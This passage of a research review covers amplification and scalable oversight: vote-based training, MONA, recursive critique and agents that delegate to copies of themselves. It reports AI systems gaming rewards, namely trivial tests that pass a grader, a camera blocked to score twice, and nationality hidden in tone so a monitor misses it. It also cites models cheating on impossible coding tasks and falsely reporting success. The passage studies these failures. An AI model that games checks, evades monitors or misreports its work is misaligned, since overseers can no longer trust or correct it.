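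The first two methods reach the right final answer almost equally often. Outcome training solved about 61% of the problems with both a right answer and sound reasoning, while imitation solved about 69%. One solution from outcome training included the claim that there are two days in a day but still reached the right number of face masks. The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed about which steps were faulty. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if only the errors that both raters saw were counted, and rise to 31.7% if every error that either saw were counted.

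Outcome training needed far less labelling, because a final answer takes one to four tokens while a written solution takes hundreds. Someone who needs only correct answers to questions like these would have little reason to collect written solutions.

The reward model narrowed the gap without more human labels. It was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its judgments matched people's step-by-step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They caution that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step, such as manipulating a user, can improve the final score.

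This experiment covers only the part of amplification in which an overseer judges the work rather than its result. The researchers did not split problems among copies of the model. Uesato and colleagues argue that feedback on steps will be competitive in general only if people come to better understand what they are judging, and they name amplification and debate as possible ways to achieve this.

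### Training on the model's own vote

Amplification replaces the answer key with an answer that several copies of a model produce together. Test-time reinforcement learning does the same in a simple form. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version in which a model writes 64 answers to a question, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards the answers that match it. The vote takes the place of the amplified system, although no overseer splits the question into subquestions.

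Zuo and colleagues trained models on each benchmark's questions without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score fell slightly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Gains were often smaller for other model families. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

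They also trained the Qwen model on the same MATH-500 questions with the true answers. This baseline is unusually strong because it was trained on the test answers, but the model trained on votes scored close to it throughout.

On AIME, the vote initially picked the right label only 37% of the time, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. If none of the 64 answers is right and the most common one appears 11 times, the vote wrongly rewards those 11 but correctly gives the other 53 nothing, so 83% of the rewards are right. A model whose mistakes are scattered can therefore receive a useful signal even when its vote is wrong.

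The labels also improve as the model does. In one run, the trained model's average answer scored more than 20 points above the original model's majority vote, which supports the idea of repeating the loop. But the vote helped least on hard questions, which are the ones amplification is meant for. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45 points on the easiest of the five levels of MATH-500 and only 17 on the hardest.

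### When vote training collapses

The early gains can disappear if training continues. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with votes and once with true answers. At first, training with votes worked as well or better. Later, the copies' answers agreed more and more but became less accurate. They also adjusted the training settings for five rewards based on the model's own answers or confidence. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

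Their analysis shows how agreement feeds on itself. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β measure how strongly the training penalises changes to the model. If training fully optimised one round's reward, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With β = 1, the most common answer's share would grow from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates move only part of the way toward these values. The formula gives the same result whether or not that answer is right.

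*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 steps of training on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model gave 0 as its final answer to every question. In one problem, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then answered 0. It received full reward because every copy gave the same answer.

Some collapses may be avoidable. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two sources of error, one of which is that the model's most likely answer is wrong. A larger sample won't correct the vote in that case, but an outside check might. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to stop a popular wrong answer from gaining votes. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) treats training as a race between the leading answers to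 each question and predicts which questions are still undecided. A developer could use such predictions to decide where an overseer's time would help most.

The number of training problems also matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites earlier work in which training was stable on 128 problems or fewer, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. It traces this collapse to a direction shared by the problems' updates. Removing that direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it caused the collapse again.

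Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, also found that shared errors do the damage. Training combines many questions in each update, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong labels therefore matter only if many of them push the model in the same direction. If each reward is flipped at random with probability ε, below one half, the expected update is

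$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\,G$$

where G is the update from true answers. Flipping 20% of the rewards makes the expected step 40% smaller but doesn't change its direction.

Wilson and colleagues compared flipping rewards at random with flipping them by a rule based on response length. They measured agreement with the correct update on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Flipping 20% of rewards at random left agreement at about 1, while flipping by the rule reduced it to 0.77 at 10% of rewards and 0.29 at 20%. An overseer who makes random mistakes 20% of the time could therefore do less harm than one who makes the same mistake 10% of the time. A fixed method of decomposition could easily repeat one mistake, as with the tram passengers counted twice.

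The errors in actual majority votes behaved like random flips, which helps explain the early success. In one run, 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems had a wrong majority answer at the start. After 20 updates, the majority answer was right for 13 of them, although the model had not trained on any of the 66.

Training on true answers still produced a better model. After 20 updates, the accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points with vote training and 26.2 with true answers. But the accuracy of a vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with vote training, compared with 84.5% with true answers. Vote training therefore achieved about nine tenths of the gain in single-answer accuracy but about a quarter of the gain in the accuracy of the 64-answer vote. The accuracy of the combined answer matters more for amplification, because the next round trains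 on what the copies produce together. The runs were short and used a single 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so other models may behave differently.

### Approving steps before the results are known

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to take actions that lead to high rewards later, even if nobody understands why they work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed this incentive by training each step only on

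$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

Here r^I is the step's immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. Rewards for later steps never affect the training of earlier ones, so the model learns to plan ahead only in ways the overseer expects to work. The method resembles approval-based amplification without the decomposition, and an amplified system could supply r^A.

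Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same rewards. In one task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A separate model rewarded it for correct tests but didn't check whether they covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that wrote correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. It earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on good hidden tests. They ran each method ten times.

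In a second task, the model approved or rejected invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of their cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model first rewrote each application without the nationality, then decided from the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. For the same income and expenses, it wrote more doubtfully about an English applicant than a Welsh one. The monitor almost never penalised this. The MONA model scored lower, about as well as possible without using nationality.

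The third task was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in front of a camera. Agents that learned from rewards further in the future blocked the camera with a box to score twice, but MONA agents didn't. Farquhar and colleagues then added noise to the overseer's judgments. Even with a lot of noise, letting the agent learn from somewhat later rewards could restore good performance without teaching it to cheat.

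MONA's drawback is that the model won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which expert players at first took for a blunder. A model trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. The paper's three tasks were all built to reward cheating, so its experiments don't measure this loss. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected test results. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended that developers rely on better monitoring for the systems of the time and study MONA for more capable ones.

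Another experiment shows how an amplified overseer could lose this protection. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval for the first step. The model again learned to covertly include nationality in its rewrites. H could make the same mistake by asking a copy to carry out a plan and then rating the plan by how well it turned out. A developer who adds outcome reward to make amplification more competitive runs a similar risk if rewards for later steps affect the training of earlier ones.

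### Critiques of critiques

An overseer who can't solve a problem may still be able to judge an argument about it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier with each layer of criticism. One person answers an exam question. Another reads two such answers, writes a critique and gives their own answer. A third does the same with two critiques. The experiment used 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. In school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques.

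A critique of critiques takes about as much work as five answers, so Wen and colleagues also tested votes that took the same amount of work. A vote over plain answers scored 82% in mathematics. Across the five exams, critiques of critiques beat votes over plain answers by 1.6 to 8.8 percentage points. They led votes on ordinary critiques by at most 4 points, and on one exam they had no lead. One question is worth 1.6 points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

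People could also judge models that outperformed them. On an English exam, people working alone scored 34% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 66%. People who read the model's answers scored 67%, those who also read its critiques scored 64%, and those who also read critiques of the critiques scored 72%. Reading the model's output helped a great deal, but adding layers of critique didn't help consistently.

Models had more trouble criticising themselves. When Qwen2.5-14B compared a right answer with a wrong one, it gave the right answer 55.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it gave the right answer 1.1% of the time. These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of what a current model could do. The experiment covers only the checking that an overseer would do. Nobody trained a model on the critiques or compared the result with outcome-reward training.

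### Can reward teach decomposition?

If a model could learn from reward alone how to split up tasks, developers wouldn't need H's demonstrations. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) tests this on the task of working out a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. One network proposes subgoals and another writes the code for them. The first network got 75–80% of its training decompositions right when training included examples of good subgoals, but only 2–9% with reward alone.

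Much of this failure did not show up in the reward. On one set of training tasks, the second network's accuracy still rose to 58–60%, compared with 70–73% when the subgoals were taught directly. On new tasks, the pair trained by reward alone solved fewer than 20%. This result comes from a single run in a narrow domain, but it is a reason to keep people's decompositions in the training data and to test decompositions separately from the final score.

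Decomposition could also improve outcome training. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and Sacha, 2026) divides the single score for a long attempt among a fixed list of subtasks. A review of the attempt then finds the steps where each subtask affected the result, and those steps get most of that subtask's share. If this works well, amplification will have to compete with baselines that also use decomposition. But the method still trains on results, so it doesn't offer MONA's protection against multi-step cheating.

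### When nobody can check the answer

In the mathematics experiments, training on outcomes took little compute and was hard to outperform. In the test-writing task, the outcome-trained model scored higher on its own reward but actually performed worse. The researchers could detect this only because they had hidden tests, and many important tasks have no comparable check.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. People's judgment is systematically wrong on others, such as deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about the next. Training on human approval then favours the mistakes that reviewers miss.

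Current training already produces some errors of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can catch many of these cases because they know the task was impossible, but they wouldn't already know that a safety argument or transit plan was flawed.

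Amplification is supposed to help here, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of decomposition are enough. Some subquestions will still require difficult judgments that experts disagree on, and nobody knows how often splitting a question in alignment research makes it easier to judge.

Combining the answers is also difficult when they rest on the same assumptions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten experiments each have a 50% chance of missing this. If the experiments are independent and all ten find nothing, the probability that the model has such goals falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that would make every one of them miss the problem, the probability falls only to about 9%. H could therefore be far too confident in the conclusion even if every subanswer accurately reports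 its experiment.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying such tasks in cases where someone knows the answer. Experts can grade work that non-experts can't judge, and researchers can use completed projects whose results appeared after the model's training text ends. To test amplification, researchers could train three models. The first would train on non-experts' direct ratings, the second on ratings the non-experts reached by splitting up the work with copies of the model, and the third on the best automatic reward available, such as passing a set of software tests. Experts who played no part in the training would then grade the work of all three. The researchers should also record how highly the non-experts rate the final work. If a model's ratings from non-experts rise while its grades from experts fall, it has learned to produce work that looks better than it is.

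## Testing agents that delegate to copies of themselves

Amplification assumes that several coordinated copies of a model can do at least slightly better than one. Some recent agents hand parts of a task to copies of themselves, which tests this assumption directly. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex let a model start subagents, and researchers have begun to train models to use them well.

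### From the root agent to the combined answer

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe a system of this kind in *Recursive Agent Optimization*. The agent that receives the task, called the root, works in a live Python session, where it writes a few lines of code, sees the result and writes more. It can call a function that starts a new copy of the same model on a subtask. The copy begins with an empty context window and may start copies of its own. The agent that started a copy receives only its answer, not its working (*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, 2026). The root's code can store that answer, merge it with others or pass it to the next copy. Independent subtasks can run at the same time.

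The main test, TextCraft-Synth, is a text game modelled on crafting in Minecraft. To make a target item, the agent must first make its ingredients, which may need ingredients of their own. The root agent can delegate each ingredient to a copy of itself, which can delegate in turn. Hard tasks involve seven to nine levels of crafting. The root plays the role of H in amplification, but it learns how to split tasks through training on reward instead of from a person.

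Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, use a similar design for very long inputs. The text is stored in a variable, and the root model receives only a short description of it, such as its length and opening words. The root model then writes code that cuts the text into pieces and calls a model on each piece, so a short loop can start thousands of calls.

### Training parents and children together

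In Recursive Agent Optimization, every copy in the tree earns a reward for its own task and a possible bonus for delegating well. For a copy with task X and n children,

$$R(X) = s(X) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(c_i)$$

Here s is a success score between 0 and 1, $c_i$ is the subtask given to child i, and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ at 0.4, a copy that succeeds along with half of its children gets a reward of 1.2. When Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of successful children instead of the share that succeeded, the model learned to start many copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate collapsed.

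Training compares each copy's reward with the average root reward from other attempts at the same task. Every level of the tree gets equal weight, because otherwise the many copies near the bottom would dominate. In the crafting game, a program checks whether each copy made what its parent asked for. In the other two tests, Oolong-Real and DeepDive, GPT-5-mini judges the children's work. Oolong-Real has questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and DeepDive has research questions that need a chain of web searches.

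The baseline is the same model trained by reinforcement learning to do the whole task alone. The token counts and times below cover only tasks on which both agents had some success.

| Test | Score alone | Score with copies | Tokens alone | Tokens with copies | Seconds alone | Seconds with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, all levels | 73% | 96% | 1,029,000 | 196,000 | 36 | 20 |
| Crafting, hard | 20% | 88% | 8,619,000 | 1,225,000 | 180 | 73 |
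| Oolong-Real (out of 1) | 0.203 | 0.320 | 15,100 | 324,800 | 13 | 175 |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% | 19,900 | 561,400 | 13 | 233 |

Delegation saved tokens in the crafting game because a single agent rereads its whole history at every step. Most of that rereading can come from a cache at a lower price, and the recursive agent wrote nearly three times as much new text on hard tasks. Even so, if reading a cached token costs a tenth as much as reading a new one, and writing a token costs five times as much, the recursive agent is about a third cheaper. On the other two tests, it used more than 20 times as many tokens as the single agent. It was also slow on DeepDive because each search depended on the last, so only 1.6% of the subtasks ran in parallel, compared with 84% in the crafting game.

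Giving the single agent more attempts didn't close the gap with the recursive agent. With 25 attempts at each hard crafting task, it succeeded at least once on 48% of them, using about twice as many steps as the recursive agent. On Oolong-Real, the best of 25 attempts, chosen with the answer key, averaged 0.291. Gandhi and colleagues report no such comparison for DeepDive, where the recursive agent answered 20 of 50 questions correctly and the single agent answered 12.

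The single-agent baseline had two disadvantages. On Oolong-Real, both agents trained with a context window of 32,000 tokens, but the transcripts had at least 55,000. The single agent couldn't read them in full, so it learned to search for keywords. The recursive agent also had checks on its subtasks, which gave it more training signal. When Gandhi and colleagues removed those checks in a shorter crafting run, the recursive agent's success rate fell from 89% to 79%.

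### Letting the model mark its own subtasks

On tasks without an answer key, a developer would have no program to check the subtasks. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, have the parent write a marking scheme for each subtask before the child begins. The scheme lists criteria with weights that add up to 1. When the child finishes, the same model gives it a score of

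$$s = g \sum_j w_j c_j$$

where g is 1 if the child completed the subtask and 0 if it didn't, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion j, and $c_j$ is the mark for it. A child that gets full marks on a criterion worth 0.5, half marks on one worth 0.3 and nothing on one worth 0.2 scores 0.65.

A model that writes and applies its own marking schemes could learn to write easy ones. To prevent this, Lyu and colleagues sometimes run the same subtask eight times and use an outside checker to identify the successful attempts. They reward marking schemes that score the successes above the failures. A third reward applies only if the whole task succeeds, and gives each delegation credit for the share of the tree's lowest-level copies that worked under it. Of every 20 training updates, 16 train the model to do tasks, two to delegate and two to write marking schemes.

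They tested a 4-billion-parameter model on the crafting game and on TextWorld-Sync, a cooking game in which copies share a kitchen and may need the same knife. The table gives average success rates.

| Method | Crafting (%) | Cooking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 23.1 | 13.0 |
| Untrained, allowed to delegate | 26.4 | 16.8 |
| Best single-agent training | 33.1 | 39.3 |
| Recursive Agent Optimization | 68.9 | 51.9 |
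| Own marking schemes, with no training in writing them | 72.3 | 51.1 |
| Full method | 74.3 | 65.1 |

The second-to-last row is the most relevant to amplification. That model had no outside labels for its subtasks, yet it did about as well as Recursive Agent Optimization, which had a label for every subtask. The model without subtask labels still got feedback from the game on whether the whole task had succeeded.

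The full method needed about a quarter as many calls to an outside judge in the cooking game as Recursive Agent Optimization did. But training took 24 hours, compared with 13 for Recursive Agent Optimization and about eight for a single agent. Lyu and colleagues don't report how many tokens the finished agents use per task. Their single agents solved none of the tasks in the two hardest levels of either game, perhaps partly because the context window held only about 10,000 to 13,000 tokens. Gandhi and colleagues' single agent also scored zero on hard crafting tasks with a window of 8,000 tokens, but it reached 20% with a larger one.

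### Where delegation helps and where it hurts

Untrained teams have a much more mixed record. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, with the same tools, prompts and limit on total iterations. In financial analysis, a coordinator with several helpers raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, because the helpers could research different sources at once. In PlanCraft, another game based on Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8% and the teams scored 17.0% to 34.6%. Teams also did 2% to 15% worse than one agent at repairing software.

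The two crafting games gave opposite results partly because the tasks differ in length. One PlanCraft task takes a single agent three steps: look up a recipe, place the stone and craft a wall. A team gave the recipe lookup to one agent and an inventory check to another, although neither job needed a helper. In TextCraft-Synth, a single agent took 252 steps on average for the hard tasks it solved. Gandhi and colleagues had also trained their model to delegate, while Kim and colleagues only prompted theirs. Without such training, the model that Lyu and colleagues used did worse on easy crafting tasks when it could delegate (74% against 79%) but still did better on medium ones (27% against 14%).

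A limit on iterations doesn't guarantee equal computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* instead compares one agent with five kinds of team, all with the same maximum number of reasoning tokens, on questions that link several facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the teams 33.3% to 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the best team 42.3%. Teams often considered more people and places, which sometimes led them to the right answer but more often to a wrong one. In one set of questions, only the team was right on 72 and only the single agent was right on 124. A team did clearly better than the single agent when the experimenters replaced 70% of the text's tokens with random ones.

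*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers an explanation for these conflicting results. A model becomes less reliable as its context fills up, and a fresh copy avoids some of that loss. But each handoff has a cost, since the parent has to explain the subtask and may leave out something important. If A is the total loss that fresh copies could avoid and h is the cost of a handoff, delegation can win only when

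$$A > h$$

When this condition holds, agents that delegate do better than agents that don't, provided the task is long enough and its parts are fairly independent. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports little benefit on tightly coupled tasks, and no reliable benefit from adding more agents or levels of delegation.

*Recursive Language Models* separates the benefit of delegation from the benefit of keeping the text outside the context window. At depth 0, the root model can run code on the text but can't call a model. At depth 1 it can call a model, and at depths 2 and 3 the models it calls can make calls too. The table gives scores out of 100.

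| Task | Root model | Ordinary use | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about computer code | GPT-5 | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 20 | 66 | 56 | 54 | 44 |
| Classifying and counting entries in a long list | GPT-5 | 44 | 36 | 56 | 56.5 | 58 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 36 | 43.5 | 48 | 26 | 32 |
| Comparing every pair of entries | GPT-5 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58 | 65.5 | 76 |
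| | Qwen3-Coder | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19 | 21.1 |

For questions about code, most or all of the gain came from storing the text outside the context window. Calls to other models helped GPT-5 most when the answer depended on nearly every entry, but they raised the cost. Questions that involved counting entries cost 14 cents each with GPT-5 used ordinarily and between 43 cents and $1.10 with calls. GPT-5 called the smaller GPT-5-mini, so these runs aren't a pure test of delegating to copies.

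Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with two other models, found that deeper recursion made them issue redundant calls and use far more tokens. Gandhi and colleagues' trained agent, by contrast, delegated successfully up to ten levels deep. Models therefore seem to need training, or at least guidance, to delegate well through many levels.

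That guidance can come from people. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive model, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to split the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%. This supports the idea that H's knowledge of how to split a problem helps, although some of the improvement over GPT-5.2 alone came from being able to run code.

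### How finely to split

The best size for a subtask depends on how much the model can do before it needs a new goal. Wang and colleagues, who modelled agents working through a designer's subgoals, illustrated this with an agent that has to reach a total of 100 by adding numbers. Suppose each action adds between 8 and 12, the agent gets three actions per subgoal, and it must finish within 2 of each subgoal. Two subgoals of 50 are too large because three actions add at most 36, and twenty subgoals of 5 are too small because the first action overshoots. The agent can reach four subgoals of 25. A stronger agent that adds between 16 and 24 per action can reach 50 in three actions, so it needs only two subgoals.

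Small errors also accumulate. If each stage can end up to 2 away from its goal, four stages can miss the total by as much as 8, and ten stages by as much as 20.

Experiments with language models show the same pattern. When Wang and colleagues gave an agent between one and ten subgoals for command-line tasks, its success rate peaked at six. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) varied how finely agents divided 40 cases about tax on cross-border sales. The two intermediate levels of division tied for the best accuracy, at 83%. A single false record in a valid format hurt every arrangement, especially the most finely divided ones.

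Wang and colleagues also worked out when a designer should stop adding subgoals. Another subgoal is worthwhile only if it improves the agent's chance of finishing the rest of the task by enough to outweigh the risk of failing the subgoal itself. Suppose an agent completes a prescribed stage 97% of the time. If completing it raises the chance of finishing the rest from 80% to 90%, adding the stage raises overall success from 80% to about 87% (0.97 × 0.90). If the chance rises only from 90% to 92%, adding the stage lowers overall success from 90% to about 89%. Stronger agents can finish more of the task unaided, so extra subgoals stop helping them sooner. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already scored above about 45%.

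In amplification, the model should improve every round, so subtasks that are the right size in the first round may be too small by the tenth. H would then need to delegate larger ones. A low-bandwidth overseer, who can pass on only short messages, might be unable to do that, and the model would then perform worse than a model free to choose its own subtasks.

### The missing comparison

The trained agents in the crafting, cooking and research tests learned from checked final results, and they still delegate after training, which takes extra computation on each run. Their success shows that decomposition can improve performance. Iterated amplification has to train a model without checked results, and the trained model has to work without the tree of delegated calls. The table shows which combinations Gandhi and colleagues tested on Oolong-Real.

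| Training signal | Delegates when in use | Works alone when in use |
|---|---|---|
| Checked answers | 0.320 | 0.203 |
| The amplified system's answers | Not tested | Not tested (iterated amplification) |

The main comparison is between the two entries in the right-hand column. The lower left entry would help explain any gap between them. If the model trained on the amplified system's answers did well with its copies but badly alone, the problem would be in distillation. If it did badly even with its copies, the problem would be in the training signal or the decomposition.

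*D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the lower right entry. The researchers had a model split requests that need several software tools, solve the parts and join its work into one piece of reasoning. They then trained the same model to produce that reasoning on its own, and afterwards applied reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 33.0% to 63.8% on requests that unfold over several turns, while a model trained with a similar reward but without the decomposition stage scored 26.8%. But the training used two aids that amplification would not have. Xu and colleagues showed the model reference solutions while it was splitting the requests, which they call the most important factor in its success at splitting, and they discarded any finished work that didn't match the references.

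A proper test would use questions about long transcripts rather than crafting tasks, in which an agent can check its inventory to see whether it has made the right item. A human, H, would show the model how to split questions and combine answers, and the experimenters would keep the answer key hidden until the final test. They would train the model to give the combined answers without help from its copies, then repeat the process for several rounds. The comparison model would start from the same model and train on the answer key. Both would need a context window large enough for a whole transcript, the same total training compute, counting the work of every copy, and the same number of tokens per question in the final test.

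The test also needs a third model, trained on majority votes among copies that each attempt the whole question. It should use as much compute as the other two. If it scored 0.29 and the amplified model scored 0.30, splitting the questions would have added almost nothing beyond repeated attempts.
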